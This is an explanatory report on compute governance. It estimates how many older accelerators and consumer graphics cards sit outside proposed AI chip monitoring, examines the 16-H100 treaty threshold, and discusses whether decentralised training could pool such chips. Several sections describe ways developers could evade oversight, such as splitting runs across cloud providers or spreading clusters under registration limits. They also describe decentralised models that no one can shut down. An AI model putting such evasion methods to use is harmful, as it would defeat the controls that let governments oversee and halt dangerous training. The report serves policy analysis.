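# Older and consumer AI chips outside monitoring: how many there are and whether they could be pooled for dangerous training

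## Which chips AI monitoring covers and which it leaves out

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of its internal numbers. They do this on accelerators, which are chips built for many parallel calculations, such as graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A leading developer needs thousands of them at once. Governments can count these chips, restrict their sale and inspect the buildings that hold them.

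Most proposals for monitoring AI chips cover large clusters of recent data centre chips. They leave out most gaming graphics cards in private homes and many older accelerators owned by universities, small firms and individuals. Whether this matters depends on how much computing power these chips have in total, whether anyone can trace them, whether their owners could pool them to train one model, and how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous.

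### Why the proposals start with chips

A training run needs data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in minutes and send it abroad, but chips are harder to hide and to multiply. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why computing power is a practical point of control: it is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a state can stop a sale; and quantifiable, because the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough measure of what the resulting model can do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise argue that states can put checkable controls on a physical asset more easily than on data or algorithms.

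The supply chain also makes new chips easier to monitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce them. An authority that watched these few firms could follow each new chip from the factory to its first buyer.

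These advantages shrink as chips get older and clusters get smaller. A factory record from 2021 does not show who owns a chip that has since been resold twice, and a home computer with a gaming card draws less power than a kettle, so its electricity use is hard to notice.

### Speed, cluster size and total FLOP

Rules about computing power use three different quantities, and it's easy to mix them up. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Nvidia's H100, a data centre GPU from 2022, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. A cluster's speed is the sum of the speeds of its chips. The size of a training run is a total: all the operations from start to finish, in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a cluster of identical chips,

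total FLOP = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, which is well below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Total computation depends on time as much as on speed, so a small cluster can in principle reach any total if its owner runs it for long enough.

Precision, the number of bits in each number, complicates the comparison. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a speed without a stated precision can mislead by a factor of two. US export rules account for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length. An H100 scores about 15,840 at either precision (990 × 16 or 1,980 × 8).

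To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Scher and colleagues define one H100e as 990 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or a TPP of 15,840. The research group Epoch AI instead compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed (*AI Chip Sales*). By that measure, about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips make one H100e (You, Somala and Edelman 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e by early 2026. This total covers AI chips from five large designers and excludes gaming cards.

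The A100, the data centre GPU that preceded the H100, is a typical legacy accelerator, meaning a data centre AI chip at least one generation older than those now being sold. Nvidia lists it at 312 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, compared with 990 for the H100, so one A100 counts as 0.32 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 8-bit figures give the same ratio.

The RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, counts as 0.33 H100e on the export-control measure, slightly more than an A100. That figure is based on Nvidia's listed speed of 330 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which the card reaches only when it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits. Developers normally want 32-bit totals for 16-bit training, because rounding errors build up otherwise. With 32-bit totals, the card runs at half speed, which is 165 TFLOP/s or 0.17 H100e. The A100 and H100 don't slow down with 32-bit totals.

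The choice of unit can also halve or double any estimate of how much old hardware exists. The V100, Nvidia's data centre GPU from 2017, runs at 125 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision and has no faster 8-bit mode. It counts as 0.13 H100 equivalents (H100e) by total processing performance (TPP), but about 0.06 by peak 8-bit speed.

H100e also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which Scher and colleagues judge to matter less overall than operations per second. That is reasonable for data centre chips, which have plenty of both. Gaming cards have less memory and slower links, so their H100e figure is best read as an upper limit on what they would contribute to training a large model.

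### Rules in force at the end of 2026

The main laws with a training compute threshold apply to models and their developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places transparency duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

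Neither law requires anyone to declare a chip. A university department with forty A100s, running at 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, would need about fifty years to reach the EU threshold, and these provisions wouldn't apply to its hardware until then. Both laws also depend on developers to report honestly. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report or to detect runs they don't disclose.

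The United States briefly required reports on large computing clusters under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The rule applied to clusters with a speed above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking above 100 Gbit/s. The speed threshold equals about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit. Because of the networking condition, the rule would have missed gaming cards connected over the ordinary internet, however many there were.

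US export controls apply to chips mainly when the chips cross a border or change hands abroad. A rule of 19 November 2026 also covers remote access. It requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100e), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, and it can cover chips already installed in foreign data centres. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

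Of the current rules described here, this one comes closest to covering chips in circulation. But it depends on the customer's nationality, so owners who train models on their own hardware, or rent it to American or European companies, don't have to report anything under it. A cluster of 758 H100e is also large enough that, at 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP in about five months.

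Two bills before the US Congress would add to this. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause the development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports. Like the EU Act, it counts a model's training operations. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips before anyone exports them or transfers them within a foreign country, according to its text in US Congress records. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. The requirement would not cover chips that stay with their present owner or are sold inside the United States.

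### A threshold of 16 H100s

The strictest of the published proposals goes far below all of these numbers. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that argues for halting the development of AI smarter than humans. Their draft treaty, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide agreement with three tiers of training:

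- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the authorities.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, get approval from inspectors and use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.

A separate ban applies to further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from running those models, but aim to stop large modifications.

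To enforce these limits, the draft requires owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100e and place it in a monitored facility. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Three standard eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would qualify.

The formula above links the thresholds. At 8-bit precision an H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so sixteen of them at 50% utilisation perform 16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16. At that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes 730 days, or two years. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. At 16-bit precision both times double. The table applies the same calculation to the other thresholds.

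| Training run (FLOP) | Rule or proposal | Time on 16 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: approval required | 7.3 days | 1.3 |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: ban on further training of existing models | 73 days | 13 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: ban on all training | 2 years | 130 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | 20 years | 1,300 |
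| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 200 years | 13,000 |

The limit is 16 chips, rather than 8 or 1,000, mostly because of the two-year figure. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could pass 10^22 FLOP within days, but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues think that training on 16 H100s for a realistic length of time probably poses minimal risk, provided that governments also restrict research into better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

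They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many.

The last reason for not setting the line lower is that a lower one would be even harder to enforce. Clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find, and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their line is already at a size where they expect this difficulty, but they allow that it may have to drop to 8 H100e.

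The argument about training time holds for a new model trained on a single cluster, but it is weaker for two rows of the table. The owner of 16 H100s, a cluster that nobody has to declare, could complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, which is enough to break the ban on modifying existing models. A single H100 passes 10^22 FLOP in about four months. For these smaller runs, the treaty would rely on people to report themselves.

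The two-year figure also assumes that owners don't combine their clusters. Ten clusters of 16 H100s, if they could work together without losing efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The draft forbids this, since the ten would then be "networked to perform workloads together" and count as one large cluster. But an inspector who visited any one of the sites would find a legal number of chips. The protection the threshold gives therefore depends partly on how much slow connections between the sites hamper training.

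The point about hobbyists is weaker than it looks because it uses the price of H100s. By TPP, 48 RTX 4090s exceed 16 H100e, and at the card's launch price of $1,599 they would have cost about $77,000. That's still far more than a household spends on games, but a rendering studio or a large gaming café could own that many. Read literally, the draft treaty would require such a café to register, because its definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can repurpose for AI.

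### The hardware that stays outside

An earlier proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), covered a different set of chips. Under this proposal, data centre chips would regularly save traces of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had done. Shavit applied it only to what he called "ML chips", such as the A100, H100 and Google's TPUs, and excluded others, such as the RTX 4090.

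Shavit had a technical reason and an ethical one for leaving consumer GPUs, the graphics chips that companies sell mainly for games, out of monitoring. These chips have slower links to one another, and the largest training runs lose a great deal of efficiency without fast links. Enforcing rules on them would also require a state to police what citizens do on their personal computers, which Shavit considered highly unacceptable.

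Shavit's system would cover chips based on their type, while the 2025 treaty draft would cover them based on their quantity. A warehouse with 10,000 RTX 4090s would be outside Shavit's system but covered by the treaty. An office with ten H100s would be covered by Shavit's system but not by the treaty. Even under the treaty, which is stricter on consumer hardware, four kinds of chips could remain unmonitored.

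**Gaming cards** include desktop cards and the graphics chips in gaming laptops. Each equals a fraction of an H100e, and most are the only one in a private home, so almost no owner has close to 16 H100e.

Nvidia and AMD sell **workstation cards** to engineers, designers and research groups. The cards often use the same chips as gaming cards but have more memory, which makes them more useful for AI. A small office with a handful of them is far below the threshold.

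**Legacy accelerators in small clusters.** An owner can hold 50 A100s or 126 V100s on one site without exceeding 16 H100 equivalents. Many university clusters are within that limit, so their owners would not have to declare them even under this treaty.

**Loose chips** are accelerators that don't belong to any cluster, such as spares and second-hand units. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that private citizens could assemble an unmonitored cluster from them. Under their draft, states would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above 1 H100e but wouldn't have to register every chip, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose H100-class chips to be left once states have catalogued the clusters. That expectation applies to chips as powerful as an H100. The draft's sales monitoring wouldn't cover a sale of one A100 or two RTX 4090s, since either is below 1 H100e.

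Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic. They assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This would cover more of the legacy accelerators, but not chips outside data centres.

Shavit saw in 2023 that this would limit his own system. By then, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of data centre chips, many without the security features his design needed, and he doubted that governments could locate all of them. He expected these chips to matter less as newer ones got faster. Until then, he wrote, they and other unmonitored hardware set a lower bound on the size of training run inspectors could reliably detect.

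## Three views on whether unmonitored chips matter

Some researchers think nobody could assemble enough scattered, unmonitored chips to train a dangerous model. Others reply that new training methods already let developers work around rules written for large sites. A third group agrees that the chips are mostly harmless today, but expects that to change within a few years as better algorithms reduce the computing power that training needs.

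Much of the dispute is about decentralised training, which means training one model on machines in many places, connected by ordinary internet links. Most owners of unmonitored chips have only a few. To train a large model, they would have to either pool their chips this way or move them into one building, where an authority would be more likely to find them.

### Scattered chips are too few and too slow

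The case for tolerating the gap goes like this:

1. The models that pose the gravest risks are the most capable ones, and training those takes the most computing power.
2. Only a few organisations own that much computing power, and they are easy to identify.
3. Small owners who pool their chips over the internet are far behind those organisations and will stay behind for years.
4. So a government that watches the large owners will see the training runs that matter, and can leave everyone else alone.

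In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears about dispersed training are overstated. Only around a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply a frontier training run (one that matches the largest of its time). A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies already collect data on how heavily customers use rented chips, and they could share it to spot a customer who splits a run among several of them. A secret builder would also need fibre-optic cables between the sites, and the construction work to lay them is easy to see.

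This is a good answer to the worry that a large company will replace one huge data centre with ten smaller ones. It applies much less to gaming cards, because their owners have already bought them, need no cloud company and use their existing internet connections. For ordinary computers, the article relies on Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who thinks the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training and calls the idea almost impossible.

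Erdil's colleague Jaime Sevilla later reached a different view of the engineering. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which draws on more than 100 papers, concludes that frontier training over the internet is technically feasible because developers have found many ways to send less data between machines. Sevilla still thinks it is unlikely this decade because there won't be enough chips available. The largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing power used in decentralised runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised training would catch up in roughly five and a half years, around mid-2031. Sevilla expects decentralised runs to keep growing that fast for only three to six years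 before the networks run out of chips to recruit. The biggest companies have little reason to join, since they can afford their own, more efficient data centres.

Erdil and Sevilla reach the same conclusion, but their reasons would fail in different circumstances. If slow connections are the obstacle, the gap stays tolerable until someone finds a way around them. A shortage of willing owners could disappear once somebody pays enough of them to take part.

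The first step is the weakest, because it measures danger by distance from the frontier. A network can be far behind the frontier and still train a powerful model. Sevilla estimates that a network as fast as the largest volunteer computing project so far could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, twice the EU's threshold and twenty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Sevilla accepts that where enforcement relies on large data centres, decentralised projects limit which models can be regulated.

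Transformer notes, however, that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores, is easier to spread out than the initial training on text because it needs fewer updates between chips. As developers do more of it, they may need fewer of the large buildings and cable projects that Heim and Pilz count on. Erdil cautioned that researchers didn't yet understand this form of training well.

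### Training no longer needs one large site

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) describe what could go wrong if training spreads across many locations. They first distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, which they define more narrowly than most, a community supplies the chips and no central body coordinates the run. No network had fully achieved this by mid-2025, though the startup Prime Intellect was aiming to. Heim and Pilz's reassurance applies mostly to distributed training, while gaming cards and small clusters matter mostly for decentralised training.

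Compute governance assumes that a large training run needs a large site, so an authority can find the site, question its owner and, if necessary, turn off the power. Newer training methods let groups of chips exchange data up to 500 times less often, so ordinary internet connections may be fast enough. A large run might then have no large site or single owner, and the authority would lose its means of control. Kryś and colleagues describe four risks that follow from this.

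One view is that unmonitored chips matter because they could make powerful models available to many more people. Owners of small clusters, and possibly of gaming cards, could jointly build models that were previously out of their reach. Kryś and colleagues think post-training, which is further training that improves an existing model, is particularly suited to slow connections. It also takes less computing power than building a model from scratch, so owners with few chips could achieve the most there.

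They also worry about "shutdownability", the ability to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous or is being misused. Even after a developer releases a model's weights, running it on a large scale requires specialised chips, which usually sit in a data centre where the authorities can intervene. In a fully decentralised network, the remaining machines reorganise and carry on when one drops out, so the authorities may have nowhere to intervene.

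In "compute structuring," a developer divides one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a modest amount of computing, much as a bank customer might split a large deposit to stay under a reporting limit. Training methods that need less communication between machines make this more practical. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies could detect it if they shared information, but found that work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring was too slow to keep up with the risk.

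The remaining risk is that a large training run on pooled chips could go undetected. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households. The same demand spread over thousands of ordinary buildings would not stand out.

Kryś and colleagues think compute governance, including export controls, is still useful. Training with less communication takes at least as many operations, so having more chips remains an advantage. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can adopt any improvement that decentralised developers find. If decentralised models lag far enough behind and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene. They also call for a precise estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer GPUs and small clusters. Without that estimate, their argument shows that the rules have a weak point but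 not how large a model someone could train by exploiting it.

An earlier newsletter essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, considers the rules brittle for a more general reason. Written soon after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it points out that nearly everyone in AI gains from better decentralised training. Large companies struggle to get enough electricity in one place, universities and startups are short of chips, and Chinese developers face export controls. Research on these methods will therefore continue even if nobody wants to evade a rule. The essay treats a training run across millions of home computers as conceivable but unlikely.

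More recently, Rahman (2026) argued in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers who want to avoid regulation may arrange their hardware to escape registration. Rahman proposes countermeasures that include whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Rahman is on the same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as Scher and colleagues, so some of the people who worry about evasion also want strict chip limits.

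### Companies that want training to spread

Some companies agree that training can happen outside large data centres, and they welcome it. One is Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that only a few companies can afford to build frontier models, and that those companies will collect most of the resulting profits and power. He wants a "publicly owned" competitor to this "emerging oligopoly", trained on pooled consumer hardware.

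Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that freely released models won't provide that competition for long, because no company can keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Long would instead give contributors a share of the model proportional to the computing they supply. The model would stay split across their machines, so nobody could take a complete copy and strip out its safeguards. Anyone could inspect the training data and methods, and smaller countries could own part of a frontier model without building one themselves. Long concludes that the overall risk from AI would fall.

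Gensyn's *GPT@home* makes a similar case against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies. It notes that gaming cards and Apple laptops often beat data centre chips on performance per dollar. It also acknowledges that current methods need heavy communication, that one failed chip can halt a run, and that GPT-4's cluster alone had about three times the peak computing power of the largest volunteer project. Gensyn thinks developers can now overcome these problems.

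Investors had put about $43 million into Gensyn and $7.6 million into Pluralis by mid-2025, by Kryś and colleagues' count. Both companies need investors and contributors to believe that pooled chips can compete with the largest developers, which is a reason to discount their estimates of how large these networks could become. Long's main evidence is Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. But Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point operations, as Long acknowledges. The figure shows how much hardware a financial reward can attract, but it is weak evidence of how many chips suitable for AI are available.

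Long's account of the risks is more persuasive because it runs against the company's interest. The "No-Off Problem" is that a model keeps working as long as enough of the network stays online. To stop it, all the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, although they earn money by staying and newcomers could earn money by joining. Outsiders could spend heavily to derail a dangerous run if the network checked contributions only loosely, but if the checks were almost perfect, their only option might be to disrupt the communication infrastructure. Long calls the No-Off Problem the most significant long-term risk of the approach, and it is essentially the loss of shutdownability that Kryś and colleagues describe.

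Long's claim that overall risk would fall depends partly on nobody being able to copy the whole model. In 2024 Long had not yet published a technical design for this, and no existing network had all the features a large decentralised run would need.

### Better algorithms make small clusters more dangerous

Scher and colleagues think monitoring can work now, but only for a limited time. Their reasoning is:

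1. Each year, better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, historically by a factor of about three.
2. The size of cluster that an authority has to monitor therefore shrinks by the same factor.
3. Below some size, clusters become so common that only a very intrusive state could monitor them.
4. So chip monitoring lasts a few years, unless governments also stop research into better algorithms.

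At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. The last of these is equivalent to fewer than two RTX 4090 gaming cards. Scher and colleagues write that "eventually, widespread consumer computers would become dangerous".

They worry even more about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Steady improvement would give governments time to lower the limit, but another jump might come without warning, and a method other than deep learning might need far less computing power from the start. Their treaty would therefore restrict research as well as chips. They regret having to propose this but think it could be enforced, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands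 of people have the necessary skills.

Scher and colleagues also disagree with Shavit, who expected unmonitored chips to matter less as newer ones got faster. Older chips do make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of chips, and that even a small share can include enough to train a dangerous system. Shavit's expectation holds if the computing power needed to train a dangerous system rises along with the frontier. If that amount stays fixed or falls, an A100 at a university becomes more of a concern each year.

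Newer estimates of algorithmic progress shorten the time limit. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a yearly factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 per year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50, and stresses that the data are poor. At a factor of 10 per year, the limit of 16 H100s would shrink to half an RTX 4090 in two years. But some of the improvement may appear only in very large runs, in which case small clusters would benefit less and monitoring would work for longer.

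If the trend continues at any of these rates, delay is harmful. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper on how states that wait could lose the option of governing AI. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that introduces the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small for any government to police.

The same trend can also support the opposite policy. Hyperdimensional noted that within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with only 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. It concludes that governments should stop assuming they can control AI development and build institutions able to cope with it. Scher and colleagues would accept that small models catch up quickly, but they believe no institution could cope with a superintelligence, so they see the trend as a reason to act sooner.

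### Is a limit of 16 H100s too strict?

One objection to the draft treaty is that its limit on undeclared clusters, 16 H100s, is far lower than safety requires. The largest training runs known in late 2025 each took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. Sixteen H100s, running at 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, would need about 2,000 years to match one. On this reasoning, a cluster that couldn't match one of these runs within a human lifetime need not be forbidden, and a limit of 64 H100s would be safe enough. Sixty-four H100s would need about 500 years, or 50 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

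The reply is that the treaty is meant to stop more than the largest runs. Its ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than those runs use. At 8-bit precision, sixteen H100s would need two years to reach that threshold, but sixty-four would need only six months, so an undeclared cluster within the more generous limit could easily break the ban. The tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small. At the historical rate, algorithms improve that much in about two years, so the allowance would last 50 years only if the treaty's ban on research worked almost completely.

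MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for starting the ban at 10^24 FLOP, a run that costs about a million dollars, because nobody knows how much computing power it takes to train a superintelligence and governments should be cautious until they do. AI companies had already said they couldn't rule out that their models give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The treaty would also take a year or two to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now.

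This refutes the 2,000-year figure, but it doesn't show that a run of 10^24 FLOP is dangerous. MIRI says it considers even today's much larger models not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and it calls its threshold a gamble. How strict the limit should be therefore depends mostly on how cautious a government is willing to be. A reader who commented on MIRI's post warned that the proposed ban may be too strict to be politically feasible, since it starts far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law.

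Another commenter had the opposite worry and argued that if someone could build a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP (about 28 hours on a single H100), no government could enforce a compute limit low enough to prevent it, so a sound plan shouldn't depend on such a limit. MIRI partly agrees, since it thinks authorities probably can't reliably monitor even clusters of 16 H100s.

### Four questions behind the disagreement

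Sevilla's forecast assumes that decentralised networks will struggle to find enough chips. A large stock of idle, unmonitored gaming cards and old accelerators would weaken that assumption if their owners were willing to join.

Heim and Pilz rely on purchase records, cloud companies and visible construction to trace chips. These sources work well for a company that buys thousands of new chips, but a chip resold privately may leave none of this evidence.

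Erdil, Sevilla and Long differ on whether owners could pool unmonitored chips for training. Erdil thought this almost impossible at frontier scale, Sevilla thinks it is feasible but inefficient, and Long expects that paying owners will attract more computing power than any one company has. Even an inefficient method could be enough for a smaller training run.

How much unmonitored chips matter depends on how much training compute is dangerous. If only frontier runs are dangerous, governments have several years, because Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs used roughly a thousand times less compute. If the danger begins near 10^24 FLOP, governments have almost no margin, because the largest decentralised runs had come within a factor of two of that level by the end of 2025.

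## How many consumer graphics cards exist and what they add up to

About 300 million consumer GPUs are probably in working order worldwide, including those in gaming laptops. Together they would be about as fast as 12 million H100s. Both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody counts working cards and the estimate has to start from sales figures, a survey of gamers and Nvidia's specifications.

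### Cards sold each year

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, counts the graphics cards that manufacturers ship for desktop computers. It counted 44.8 million for 2025, according to eTeknix's *Graphics Card Sales Fall 9.9% as Desktop PCs Recover Slowly*. In *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, the firm's president, Peddie, put shipments for the first quarter of 2026 at 11.8 million. Shipments rose to 12.5 million in the second quarter, the most since early 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Peddie thinks buyers rushed to get a card before prices rose further. Shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter.

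These totals include some cards that aren't for games. Workstations, rendering farms and cryptocurrency mining farms also use them, as TechPowerUp notes.

The totals leave out laptops. By Tom's Hardware's count, Nvidia shipped about 6.1 million separate graphics chips for laptops and compact PCs in the second quarter of 2026, about half the number shipped for desktops, while AMD and Intel shipped almost none. This ratio is rough because an earlier estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* put all separate graphics chips for that quarter at around 20 million, over a million more than the later figures add up to.

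Most computers have no separate graphics chip. Of the 75.5 million PC graphics chips shipped that quarter, roughly 55 million were built into the processor. These use the computer's main memory and are far slower than separate chips, so the estimate below excludes them.

### From sales to working cards

The "installed base" figures that Jon Peddie Research publishes are forecasts for several years ahead, not counts of cards now in use. Its first-quarter report forecast 183 million cards for the end of 2029. Three months later, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* forecast 193 million for the end of 2030.

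Jon Peddie Research's forecasts also change every quarter. Its *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast 152 million cards in use at the end of 2029. The firm's next report, summarised by I-Connect007, raised that to 172 million, and the one after that to 183 million. In late 2024, according to TechPowerUp, the firm had expected only 119 million by the end of 2028. Some of the changes are hard to reconcile. When the firm raised its forecast from 152 to 172 million, it also cut its outlook for annual sales growth from −0.7% to −5.9%, which should have left fewer cards in use.

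A simpler method is to multiply yearly sales by the number of years a card lasts. Manufacturers shipped 11.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2021 and 12.7 million in the third, a pace of nearly 50 million a year. They shipped 18.2 million in the first half of 2024, which TechPowerUp reports was 46% more than a year earlier, so the pace in early 2023 was about 25 million a year. Together with the figures for 2025 and 2026, these numbers suggest an average of about 40 million desktop cards a year, or 60 million graphics chips with laptops included.

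There is much less evidence on how long cards last. AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) found one study, of a supercomputer whose GPUs usually lasted about three years. Otherwise it found only anecdotes, which suggest five years under heavy use and seven or more under moderate use. At sales of 60 million a year, lifetimes of three, five and seven or more years would mean 180 million, 300 million and 420 million or more working cards.

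This count covers working cards, whether or not anyone uses them. Tom's Hardware infers that most desktop cards sold in the second quarter of 2026 went to gamers buying in shops rather than to PC makers. A gamer who upgrades a computer has an old card left over, and some of those cards go unused.

### Which cards people own

The best evidence on the mix of models comes from Valve's monthly survey of the computers of people who use Steam, its online game store. The table gives the share of surveyed PCs with each of eight models in November 2026, from The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam. RTX 3060 потеряла лидерство*. The speeds come from Nvidia's specifications and are for 16-bit training with 32-bit running totals, the same basis as the H100's 990 TFLOP/s.

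| Card | Share of surveyed PCs | Speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 3.91% | 61.7 | 0.062 | 12 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.74% | 25.5 | 0.026 | 12 |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 3.61% | 29.1 | 0.029 | 8 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.44% | 30.2 | 0.031 | 8 |
| RTX 3050 | 3.26% | 18.2 | 0.018 | 8 |
| RTX 5060 | 3.20% | 38.4 | 0.039 | 8 |
| GTX 1650 | 2.41% | 3.0 | 0.003 | 4 |
| RTX 5080 | 1.84% | 112.6 | 0.114 | 16 |

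Advertised speeds are much higher than the speeds these cards reach in training. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070 at 988 "AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second). That figure counts 4-bit operations and assumes that the chip can skip half of the calculations because they involve zeros, so it isn't directly comparable to the H100's 990. Ordinary 16-bit training with 32-bit totals runs at a sixteenth of the advertised speed. The GTX 1650 is even slower because it lacks the circuits that newer cards use for AI arithmetic.

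The eight cards average 37 TFLOP/s, weighted by their shares, but they account for only a quarter of the surveyed PCs. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 begins 2026* lists the 30 most common models of December 2025, which made up 54% of PCs. Those 30 average about 36 TFLOP/s by the manufacturers' specifications.

The mix has become faster since then. The eight models in the table averaged 32 TFLOP/s with their December 2025 shares, so their average rose by about a sixth in eleven months. If the longer list improved as much, its average would now be about 42 TFLOP/s. For all consumer GPUs, 40 seems a reasonable round figure. The models missing from the list include the fastest cards, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090, and many old, slow ones. At 40 TFLOP/s each, about 25 cards match one H100.

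### How far to trust the Steam survey

Valve's hardware survey is voluntary and reports percentages rather than numbers of cards, as tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* explains. The survey covers only Steam users, misses cards in drawers, and probably underrepresents rendering studios and university labs, whose cards tend to be faster.

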